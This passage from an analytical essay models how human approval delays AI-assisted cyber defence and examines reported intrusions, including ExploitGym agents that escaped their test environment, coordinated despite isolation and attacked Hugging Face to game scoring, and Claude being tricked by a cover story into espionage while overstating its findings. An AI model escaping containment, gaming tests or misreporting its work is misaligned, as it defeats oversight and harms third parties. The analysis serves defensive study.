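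His security argument therefore needs limits that bind everyone, as he largely acknowledges. *Keep The Future Human* says that nobody in the race can stop alone, and that stopping it peacefully would take government intervention against companies and "unprecedented international coordination" between countries. The limits would be easiest to enforce on projects that need huge numbers of advanced chips. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, notes that very few companies supply such chips, which gives governments a possible means of control. He adds that this fails if developers do not protect their finished models, because running or adapting a stolen copy is cheap and does not require the newest chips. Inspectors watching every large data center could therefore still miss a gang with a stolen model.

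### A response center made of separate tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI could develop as a large collection of services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would help to design and test others. He drew on the way institutions already do difficult things, such as a company building an airliner that no employee could build alone. With such services, people could use enormous capability without giving any single system an open-ended goal.

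He thought this could also protect people from hostile agents. Very capable services might arrive before very capable agents, and people could use the interval to build up their defenses unopposed. People who had prepared well might then live alongside superintelligent agents that did not share their values. This depends on services having a head start and on people using it. Companies are already selling agents, so any remaining head start is over more capable future agents.

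Suppose a country sets up a national response center that uses AI services to defend its hospitals. A detection tool, which can only read and score network records, flags accounts at nine hospitals that are behaving like the nurse's. A forensics tool then examines copies of the affected disks and finds that the intruder used the same old flaw each time. A planning tool suggests three ways to contain the intrusion and lists the patient services that each would interrupt. Meanwhile, a patch-writing tool, which has no connection to any hospital, receives the flawed code and writes a repair. The officer on duty picks a plan, and engineers test the patch on a copy of the server before sending it out.

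A predictor like Scientist AI could add a check before a patch is deployed. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which software proposes deploying a patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system compares the forecasts with safety thresholds before it allows the deployment.

Each tool added to a chain makes an error somewhere in the chain more likely. If each of the four tools is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, of the time. Suppose a separate checker at each stage catches four out of five mistakes and the staff correct them. Each stage then goes wrong 1 percent of the time, and the whole chain is right about 96 percent of the time. The gain depends on the checker making different mistakes from the tool it checks. Four tools and a checker that all run on the same underlying model could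 share a weakness, and a capable intruder would look for it.

Whether the center as a whole has become an agent depends on how its staff connect the tools. If software passes every result to the next tool, carries out the best plan and starts again with fresh data, the center observes, plans and acts toward the goal of keeping the intruder out. It chooses its own steps, so it has open-ended agency even though none of its parts does. It is a larger version of the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky. If instead the officer chooses the plan and software carries out only the steps in it, the center is an institution whose staff use tools.

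One practical way to tell a collection of tools from an agent is to ask what would happen if all the staff went home. The tools would keep blocking addresses and isolating laptops under rules that people had approved, but their plans would pile up unread, while an agent would keep deciding which hospitals to disconnect and whose code to rewrite.

The center could also change from one into the other without anybody rewiring it. After the planning tool's first suggestion has been right fifty times, a tired officer may stop reading the alternatives. Aguirre asks at what point a commander's role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead", and the same question applies here. Even then, Drexler's arrangement would keep some protections that a single agent with all the same permissions would lack. The patch-writing tool still couldn't reach a hospital, and an intruder who fooled the detection tool wouldn't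 gain the powers of the other three. The staff could also replace one bad tool without shutting down the center.

### Which opponents the proposals address

If a gang or a state is directing the agent in the hospital's network, the response center is the only one of the three proposals designed to respond that night. A Scientist AI could help as one of the center's tools. Aguirre's ban would do little, because the attackers could use narrow hacking programs that his rules might allow, or a stolen copy of a banned model.

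Bengio's guardrail is best suited to preventing rogue agents, since it could block the actions an agent would take to escape its developer. But it would only stop agents whose developers were careful enough to install it. Aguirre's limits would also constrain reckless developers, provided they needed large data centers. Once a rogue agent had escaped, the response center would have to handle it much as it would a gang's agent, except that there would be nobody to arrest.

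Aguirre is most directly concerned with a rival's large, well-funded system, and his answer works only if the rival accepts the limits or somebody can impose them. Drexler's answer works only if defenders have used their head start before the rival attacks. Bengio relies on treaties and, if those fail, on a defensive agent that nobody yet knows how to build safely.

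## What human approval costs in time

The officer in the national response center still has to choose a plan, and the intruder keeps working while the officer reads. The effect of this delay depends on how long the rest of the response takes and how fast the intruder moves. Simple models with invented numbers can show which delays do the most damage.

### Where the minutes go

A defender has to detect an intrusion, investigate it, approve a response and execute it. Suppose the hospital's AI system takes 5 minutes to detect the stolen account and gather enough evidence to recommend cutting off the server. The administrator takes 20 minutes to wake up, read the recommendation, check which patients depend on the server and agree. The software then takes 1 minute to carry out the order. Human approval takes up 20 of the 26 minutes.

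Faster machines can do little about a delay like this. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole process when only part of it improves. If the improved part used to take a fraction f of the total time, and it becomes k times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

The speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − f), however large k gets. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, applies the law to a high-frequency trading program with a human overseer. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, infinitely fast machines can at most double the speed. In the hospital, the machines account for 6 of the 26 minutes, so infinitely fast ones would make the response 1.3 times as fast. Dropping the approval would make it 4.3 times as fast. Gwern expects this gap to widen as AI improves, until it is worthwhile to replace the person with a system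 that is worse in many other respects.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another and that speeding up one doesn't change the others. Defenders can sometimes make steps overlap. If the system wakes the administrator at the first odd login, the 5 minutes of investigation pass while the administrator is getting up, and the total falls to 21 minutes. But speeding up one step can also slow another, since a faster detector that raises more alerts gives the administrator more to read.

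### A race with the intruder

Amdahl's law is about speed, while the hospital wants to know whether it will stop the intruder in time. Suppose the time the intruder needs to reach its goal is random and follows an exponential distribution with mean m. This means that its chance of finishing in the next minute is always the same, however long it has been inside. If the defender's total delay is d, the chance that the intruder has not finished by then is

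P(containment) = e^(−d/m)

| Response | Delay d | Contained if m = 30 minutes | Contained if m = 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and investigate (5), approve (20), execute (1) | 26 minutes | 42% | 0.02% |
| Same, with detection and investigation ten times faster | 21.5 minutes | 49% | 0.08% |
| Approval only, everything else instant | 20 minutes | 51% | 0.1% |
| No approval | 6 minutes | 82% | 14% |

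A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, argues that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole cycle of observing, deciding and acting runs at human speed, because AI can shrink the other steps almost to nothing but cannot shrink that one. It argues that an adversary that lets machines decide would be faster by orders of magnitude, and concludes that in some settings human review guarantees defeat. The essay limits this argument to a narrow class of decisions and wants people to keep making most of the others.

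The model supports the claim about a cap. While approval takes 20 minutes, no improvement in software can raise containment of the 30-minute intruder above 51 percent. The claim about defeat is true only of fast intruders, since a defender who asks permission still contains the 30-minute intruder 42 percent of the time. Asking permission is hopeless against the 3-minute intruder, but a hospital that stops asking still fails to contain it 86 percent of the time.

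Containment depends on the ratio d/m, which defenders can lower by shortening their own delay or by lengthening the intruder's work. If the hospital keeps the administrator in charge and slows the 3-minute intruder to 30 minutes, it contains 42 percent of intrusions, three times as many as if it removed the administrator and left the intruder's speed unchanged. To contain 90 percent, the hospital would have to slow the intruder to about four hours on average with human approval, or about one hour without it.

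*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, analyzes a similar race in which the time to detection is random too. In its example, harm occurs after 50 seconds on average and detection after 10. An immediate response prevents the harm 83 percent of the time, and a response that takes another 30 seconds prevents it 46 percent of the time. Even with instant detection, the 30-second response would prevent the harm only about 55 percent of the time.

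The exponential model is crude, and its most dramatic result, 0.02 percent, is the least trustworthy because it depends on the administrator taking exactly 20 minutes every night. If the 5 minutes and the 20 minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary exponentially, the figure rises to about 3.5 percent, because on some nights the administrator is awake and responds quickly.

Real intrusions also have several steps, so very quick ones are rarer than in the model. Suppose the 30-minute intrusion consists of five consecutive steps that average 6 minutes each. A 6-minute response then contains it more than 99 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. But if the five steps average only 3 minutes altogether, the 6-minute response works about 3 percent of the time instead of 14 percent. The table therefore understates both the benefit of being clearly faster than the intruder and the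 harm of being clearly slower.

The model also assumes that the defender's delay does not depend on the intruder's choices, but an intruder may choose to arrive at two in the morning because approval takes longest then. It counts an intrusion as contained once the order goes out, although the intruder may already have a foothold on another machine. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same simplification and leaves out any harm the response causes.

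### Slowing the intruder

A separate network for the backups is one way to lengthen the intruder's work. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, asks how many such obstacles a defender needs if every one of them can be broken. In the simplest model, an intruder breaks through layers one at a time while defenders look for broken layers and repair them. The defenders hold out if

number of layers > time to find and expel the intruder / time to break a layer

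A hospital that needs 26 minutes to respond to an intruder who breaks a layer of defence every 3 minutes should have nine layers, or three if it drops the 20-minute human approval. Lohn, then at the research organisation RAND, finds it reassuring that defenders can be much slower than the attacker if they have enough layers.

That result assumes that every broken layer stays visible and gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder. Lohn also considers an intruder that covers its tracks, so that defenders can catch it only at the layer it is attacking. If defenders take an average time T to catch the intruder and it takes time τ to break each layer, its chance of getting through n layers is e^(−nτ/T). If T is 26 minutes and τ is 3 minutes, it gets through nine layers about 35 percent of the time. The hospital would need 26 layers to cut that to 5 percent. If T were 6 minutes, six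 layers would be enough.

Few hospitals could build the 26 separate obstacles that waiting for the administrator's approval would require against an intruder this fast and careful. In the simpler model, the number of layers required grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and ten simultaneous intruders would require 87. Lohn considers this "whack-a-mole" approach untenable for organisations that face many threats, unless they can impose long delays and make repairs quickly. An autonomous agent that can copy itself could turn one threat into many. Some obstacles, though, such as the disk in the locked cupboard, would delay an intruder far longer than 3 minutes.

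### When alerts wait in line

The 20-minute approval assumed that the administrator had only one alert to consider. Alerts usually arrive while the reviewer is busy with earlier ones. The simplest model of this, called an M/M/1 queue, has a single reviewer, alerts that arrive independently at random, and review times that vary exponentially. If the reviewer can handle μ alerts an hour and λ arrive, then

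mean time from alert to decision = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert can handle 4 an hour. At 3 alerts an hour, the mean time to a decision is 1 hour. At 3.8 it is 5 hours, although the workload has grown by only about a quarter. At 4 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

Against the 30-minute intruder, with the machines still taking 6 minutes, the hospital would contain about 27 percent of intrusions if it received 3 alerts an hour, but only about 7 percent if it received 3.8. An intruder could cause this drop by setting off one extra false alert every 75 minutes. The formula assumes that the hospital handles alerts in the order they arrive. Handling the most urgent first would help, provided the intruder cannot make its false alerts look urgent.

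*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents in regulated businesses, uses the version of this model that allows for several reviewers. By that formula, a second reviewer would cut the mean time at 3.8 alerts an hour from 5 hours to about 19 minutes. Further reviewers would save much less time, because the review itself still takes 15 minutes.

Besanson compares the wait for human approval with the time in which somebody can still undo the action. If nobody can review the action within that time, he wants the system to refuse it. This makes sense in his example of a purchase order for €50,000 or more, which waits up to ten minutes for a manager. It can be dangerous in defense, because refusing to cut off a compromised server leaves the intruder connected to it.

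Advice written for a company's own agents can mislead in another way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation should add reviewers, slow the system down or pause its less important agents. The hospital can add reviewers, but it cannot slow down or pause the intruder's agent. It can make better use of the paper's other suggestion, which is to let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and reserve human review for high-impact or irreversible ones.

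Real security work fits the queueing model only in part. Kuypers and Maillart (2016), in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*, studied 60,767 incidents at a large American organisation over about six years. Incidents that needed at least six hours of work arrived at random, as the model assumes. But the effort per incident varied far more than an exponential distribution allows, and the 100 largest incidents took a quarter of the total hours. These figures cover all the work of resolving an incident rather than approvals alone, but they suggest that a single case will occasionally occupy a reviewer for days while other alerts pile up. The organisation coped with a steep rise in incidents without adding many staff, possibly because large incidents had become rarer. For example, encrypting its disks had greatly reduced the work of dealing with lost laptops.

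AI assistance can make review times more uneven. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose AI produces answers with little effort, but some of them fail and come back as extra work. The average human time per task can fall while the average wait grows. Suppose an assistant cuts nine reviews in ten to 5 minutes, but the tenth takes 85 minutes because the assistant misread the evidence. The average review time falls from 15 minutes to 13. At 3 alerts an hour, the mean time to a decision still rises from 60 minutes to about 66, because alerts behind a long review have to wait.

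### The cost of acting without approval

The hospital could avoid this waiting by letting its system isolate any machine the detector flags. Suppose the network produces 10,000 events a day, 10 of them real attacks, and the detector catches every attack but also flags 1 percent of harmless events. One percent of the 9,990 harmless events is about 100, so the system would wrongly isolate about 100 machines a day. Only 10 of its roughly 110 alarms, or about 9 percent, would be genuine.

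The detector in this example is wrong about only one harmless event in a hundred, yet most of its alarms are false because harmless events are so common. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a similar case, a small network with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that misses nothing must raise a false alarm on no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react if there were 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. He also doubted that faster computers would help, because they would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions.

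The 110 alarms would overwhelm a single reviewer as well. They come to about 4.6 an hour, and the reviewer can handle only 4. With two reviewers on duty around the clock, the mean time to a decision would be about 22 minutes, close to the 20 minutes in the race model.

Combining the models gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff between speed and wrongful isolations. Against 30-minute intruders, removing human approval raises containment from 42 to 82 percent, which stops about four more of the ten daily attacks. If the reviewers had been catching every false alarm, it also causes about 100 wrongful isolations a day, or 25 for each additional attack stopped. Against 3-minute intruders, there are about 74 wrongful isolations for each additional attack stopped, because acting immediately still fails most of the time.

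To stop one more attack, 25 mistakes may be acceptable on office laptops that somebody can reconnect in a few minutes, but that would be far too many for the server that carries laboratory results. The calculation assumes that every false alarm affects a different machine, though many may come from one badly configured backup program, which a technician can fix. The count also leaves out infections that intruders fake.

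Defenders have options between isolating at once and waiting for a person's approval. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every signal costs too much and ignoring signals makes a detector useless, so it proposes rules based on waiting times. In the race model, whether a short wait is acceptable depends on the intruder's speed. Each minute of waiting reduces the remaining chance of containment by about 3 percent against a 30-minute intruder and about 28 percent against a 3-minute one.

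All these figures are for reviewers who actually check what they approve. The Cipher Brief essay warns that people under pressure often approve what they cannot assess, which adds delay without adding safety. If a reviewer approved everything within 30 seconds, the hospital would lose almost no time, and containment would be 81 percent instead of 82. But the hospital would still isolate the same 100 machines by mistake, so the decision would effectively be automated.

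A more accurate detector would help more than a faster one. Making detection ten times faster raised containment by only 7 percentage points when the hospital still waited for approval. If the detector flagged only one harmless event in a thousand, acting without approval would cause between two and three wrongful isolations for each additional 30-minute attack stopped, and the managers could reasonably let the system isolate many more kinds of machine without asking.

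## Machine-speed intrusions and the defender's response

Published accounts of two intrusions by AI agents give real times to compare with these invented ones. The first was a 2025 espionage campaign directed by a state-sponsored group, and the second was a 2026 attack that nobody ordered. Most of the details come from companies that were involved and have reputations to protect.

### An espionage campaign that waited for people

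In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that somebody was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

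Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, then gave them to several instances of Claude. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second.

The group still had a human operator approve three decisions: the move from scanning a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials to reach more machines, and the final choice of what data to take. On the four-level scale, the attackers combined open-ended agency with action after human approval. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude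 spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

This approval added little to the working time. Even with the longest human time and the shortest machine time, the operator accounted for 10 of 70 minutes in the first example and 20 of 140 in the second, or one seventh in both. By Amdahl's law, removing the operator would have made either stage at most 17 percent faster. These figures count only the time people spent working, not any time Claude waited for somebody to come to the keyboard. Attackers can limit that wait by working when their staff are awake, but the hospital's administrator cannot choose when an attack happens.

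The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic considered the need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators' cover story worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A system that makes several requests a second can do a lot in ten days, but each ban cut off an account without anyone having to find the intruder inside a victim's network. Anthropic could ban the accounts because Claude runs as a hosted service. Anthropic's report describes its own response but not what the victims' security teams did, so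 readers cannot judge from it whether slow approvals let the intruders through.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Ten months later, rogue agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No operator approved their steps. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws, in a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to get a better result on the test.

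The most detailed account of how the agents cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs.

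The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and those agents were looking for a way to cheat. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Neither explanation involves ransom or sabotage, which matters a lot when judging the defense's performance.

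Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days. Most of these actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The agents still ran commands on 41 dataset-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

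The clock times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a technology company's summary of the investigation.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First action that investigators recovered, outside Hugging Face's network |
| Thursday 9 July, 04:01 | The agents control a program on another company's infrastructure, which becomes their base |
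| Saturday 11 July, 19:53 | They have full control of a Hugging Face server and begin spreading to others, eventually eleven |
| Saturday 11 July, 21:23 | They join that server to the company's private network with a key they found |
| Saturday 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen system credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after the security team cuts off network access |

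On the Saturday alone, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. People could not have reviewed a response to each action, but this wasn't necessary because a few actions mattered far more than the rest. Between 19:53 and 22:43, the agents went from having access to one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

### The signal that woke nobody

Hugging Face also used AI for defense, as a bounded tool at the advice-only level. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security alerts, separating real signals from everyday noise, and that the company discovered the intrusion when this system connected several alerts.

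The tool recognized an attack, but according to PacketSafari (2026), the combined signal did not receive a high enough priority and did not wake the on-call team quickly enough. The security training site TryHackMe also attributes the lost response time to this failure. noze instead says that nothing connected the signals while the attack was running, but Hugging Face itself says that connecting them revealed the compromise.

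The early evidence was easy to underrate, partly because it arrived on a weekend. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explains in a post for the training company SANS that the agents' first probes looked like many minor events, none serious enough to wake somebody.

More than 42 hours passed between 19:53 on Saturday and the last recovered action. Waiting 20 minutes for an administrator to approve a response would have used less than 1 percent of that time. The far greater problem was that no request for approval reached a person in time.

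A pre-authorized rule might not have done better either. A rule that isolates a server when the detector rates an attack as serious does nothing if the detector rates it as minor. An autonomous defensive agent that relied on the same rating might also have done nothing. Hugging Face could have set a lower threshold for automatic action, but would then have had to accept more false alarms.

If the detector had raised a serious alarm at 19:53 and Hugging Face's response had taken as long as the hospital's, with 6 minutes of machine time and 20 minutes for approval, the order would have gone out at 20:19. That is 64 minutes before the agents joined the private network and 144 minutes before they gained administrator access. Even the busy reviewer, who takes an hour to decide, would have finished by 20:59. An overloaded reviewer, whose average wait is five hours, would have been far too late.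 OpenAI places the theft of the administrator credential closer to midnight, which would have given defenders more time.

But isolating one server at 20:19 would probably not have ended the attack, since the other agents could use the same flaw to enter another server. Somebody had to turn off the vulnerable part of the data-processing service, and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) credits that step with interrupting the intruders' progress. Turning off a service affects every customer who relies on it, so it is a harder decision than isolating a server.

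### Controls that did not need a decision

Some defenses worked without anyone having to respond. Intelliway, a technology company, reports that the system denied 84 attempts to use a credential store, a database refused a connection because the source wasn't on its approved list, and an execution policy blocked a malicious script. People had set these limits long before the attack, and the limits work equally well against fast and slow intruders.

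Intelliway also notes that no cloud command that would have changed anything succeeded. This was not entirely the defenders' doing. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it included an instruction to simulate the command rather than perform it. An intruder trying to destroy data would have left that instruction out.

Other basic controls were missing. The agents gained administrator access through a credential belonging to a shared service, which a configuration error had given far more power than it needed. They also found the key to the private network on a machine they had already compromised. noze considers these ordinary mistakes more important to the outcome than the previously unknown flaws the agents discovered. Correcting the configuration in advance would have prevented the 22:43 step, regardless of how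 quickly the defenders responded that night.

How the attack ended is also unclear. The security team cut off access on Monday, but the agents had become much less active by then. Recovered actions fell from 7,677 on Saturday to 3,892 on Sunday. METR found that many agents' runs had stopped early on Sunday but doesn't know why. The drop may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If those runs had continued, its defenders might have faced a longer and busier attack.

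### Reading 17,000 actions

AI was most useful to Hugging Face after the alarm. The security team recovered some of the attacking agents' logs from their outside base, then gave its own analysis agents the full log of more than 17,000 events and had them reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, it explains that doing this by hand was impractical because the few successful steps were hidden among thousands of failures.

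Much of the material was also encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the intruders' key. A defender who stopped at the simple search would have left the other three quarters unchanged and possibly still usable.

The first models Hugging Face tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, were hosted services and refused much of this work. Investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety systems could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Investigators therefore also did not have to send the stolen credentials outside the company.

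So the defenders did face a delay, though it came from their supplier's software rather than from waiting for their own managers' approval. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost. The company does not object to safety measures on hosted models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an incident. A hospital would have to buy the equipment and train somebody to use it. One reader asked whether organisations with few processors could manage this, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough.

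The analysis is good evidence that a system that only reads logs and reports what it finds can handle an enormous volume of machine activity and give people a summary they can act on. It is weaker evidence that such a system can keep up with an attack in progress, since hours of analysis are acceptable afterwards but would have been too long on Saturday evening.

The agents' false trails also limited what defenders could learn from analysis. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover test code looked just like hidden malware. Replacing the machines was easier than working out which were safe.

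### A person decided to let it continue

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, nearly two weeks before that attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an internal software repository to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

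The repository failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked credentials, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had begun using another flaw to reach the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings of this kind. The company concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

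On 27 June, unlike at Hugging Face, the alert reached people and they investigated it. They then made what looks like the wrong decision, which a faster approval process would only have sped up.

A pre-authorized rule might have helped here, such as one that stops any test whose agents scan OpenAI's internal network until somebody has reviewed it. A false alarm would waste some computing time and delay a result, which is much less harmful than cutting off a hospital server. The post-mortem that Lee helped write similarly recommends that companies running agents name a person responsible for each one and settle beforehand who has authority to shut it down. Stopping one test would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face began their runs after the July repairs. OpenAI would have had to keep such tests suspended until it understood how agents were getting out.

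When another alert arrived on 19 July, OpenAI acted more quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six programs the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. They also stopped the tests. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier, and OpenAI learned only that day that its agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI also says that the system-level guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It had run the tests without them to measure the models' full abilities. A developer could leave out Bengio's proposed guardrails just as easily.

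### Matching the response to the consequences

The steps defenders took in July differ greatly in how much harm they do if the alarm is false. Copying a log disturbs nobody. Isolating one server may slow a service, and turning off the dataset service affects all its users. Rebuilding a third of a company's infrastructure takes a lot of work and is hard to stop halfway.

A hospital can sort its own responses in the same way. When the detector flags the nurse's account, software can immediately save the logs, copy the affected disk and isolate an office laptop. A person should decide whether to cut off the laboratory server, disconnect a whole building or wipe and rebuild machines. While the administrator is waking up, the software can prepare for those steps, for example by listing the patients who depend on the server.

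The earlier numbers can be turned into a rule for deciding which responses belong in which group. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, g the increase in the chance of containment from acting immediately instead of waiting for approval, L the loss from a successful intrusion and C the cost of isolating a machine by mistake. If reviewers would catch every false alarm, acting immediately is better when

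p × g × L > (1 − p) × C

With the hospital's figures for the 30-minute intruder, p is about 0.09 and g is 0.4, so immediate action is better under the rule if a successful intrusion does more than 25 times as much harm as a wrongful isolation. That is easily true for an office laptop that could lead an intruder to the backups, but it may not be for the laboratory server.

Defenders can move more machines into the automatic group by finding better evidence. SANS recommends fake accounts, credentials and servers, which no employee has a reason to use. Lee argues that agents cannot easily distinguish these decoys from real ones. If six of the hospital's ten daily attackers touch a decoy, and a misconfigured program or a curious employee does so once a day, six of every seven decoy alarms are genuine. Immediate action is then worthwhile even if a wrongful isolation does twice as much harm as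 a successful intrusion. The decoys don't help against the other four attackers, and an intruder who learns to recognize them can avoid them or trigger them on purpose.

Small actions can also add up to a large one. A rule may allow software to isolate any infected laptop, but isolating 400 laptops in an hour could close a hospital. At Hugging Face, isolating all 41 compromised servers one after another would have had much the same effect as turning off part of the service. Managers could let the software isolate up to 20 machines before it has to call somebody. This cap would also limit the damage if an intruder is faking infections.

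### Whether approval was the slow step

At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running commands on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. Other intrusions have moved faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that researchers at the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An AI agent apparently directed everything after the initial break-in, and the intruder got from a public-facing program to a copy of a private database in about an hour. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a 10-hour operation in which the attacker gave the tactical work to several AI agents. The agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security.

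The three times measure different things, and all come from intrusions that somebody noticed and wrote about, but they give a rough idea of how much time there is for approval. A defender who notices the one-hour intruder at the start and needs 26 minutes to respond has 34 minutes to spare. If alerts are queuing and the response takes 66 minutes, it comes too late to protect the database. The 10-hour and 13-hour intrusions leave time for either response if defenders notice them early and know what to shut down.

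There is no evidence in any of these cases that an intruder succeeded because a person took too long to approve a response that was ready. At Hugging Face, the delay came before anyone was asked for approval, and ordinary configuration mistakes then made the intrusion much worse. OpenAI's staff had a chance to intervene on 27 June and chose not to. This counts against the claim that human approval is already the main reason defenders lose to agents.

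The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence that requiring approval is harmless. A defender who notices an intruder two days late cannot tell whether a 20-minute wait for approval, or a delay at any other later step, would have been too slow. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. With alerts that fast, a wait for approval could decide whether the defender stops an intruder who needs only an hour.

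## People with tools against machines in chess, Go and cyber competitions

Recorded intrusions cannot show how an alert person with good software would do against a machine working alone, because the defenders at Hugging Face and OpenAI either noticed late or misjudged what they saw. Competitions come closer to a fair test because everyone knows when the contest starts, both sides have the same time limit, and the results are scored. Chess has the longest record, covering both the years when people improved their programs' play and the years when they mostly hindered it.

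### Teams of people and programs in chess

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a computer running the chess program of his choice. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The programs warned both players of tactical blunders, so Kasparov's superior calculation gave him little advantage. Topalov used his program efficiently in defense, according to ChessBase's *The Sunday treat*. The players still chose every move and had little time to consult the machines.

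Both players in the León match had a tool, so it did not test a person with a tool against a machine alone. But it suggests that the same tool can help the weaker side more. That side could be the defender, such as a small hospital facing a skilled intruder, or the attacker, such as an unskilled criminal targeting a well-staffed bank.

A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Each side had 60 minutes for a game plus 15 seconds a move, or about 105 seconds a move in a 40-move game. Grandmasters entered with powerful computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra entered and both were eliminated before the quarter-finals. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament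 using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong human colleague.

Chess ratings show how unlikely this would have been without the machines. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the standard formula for the weaker player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

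expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The stronger of the two amateurs was rated 1685, and Dobrov's colleague was rated above 2600. A player rated 915 points below an opponent is expected to score about 0.005 points per game, or 0.02 points in four games. American and international ratings differ a little, but not enough to meaningfully change this estimate.

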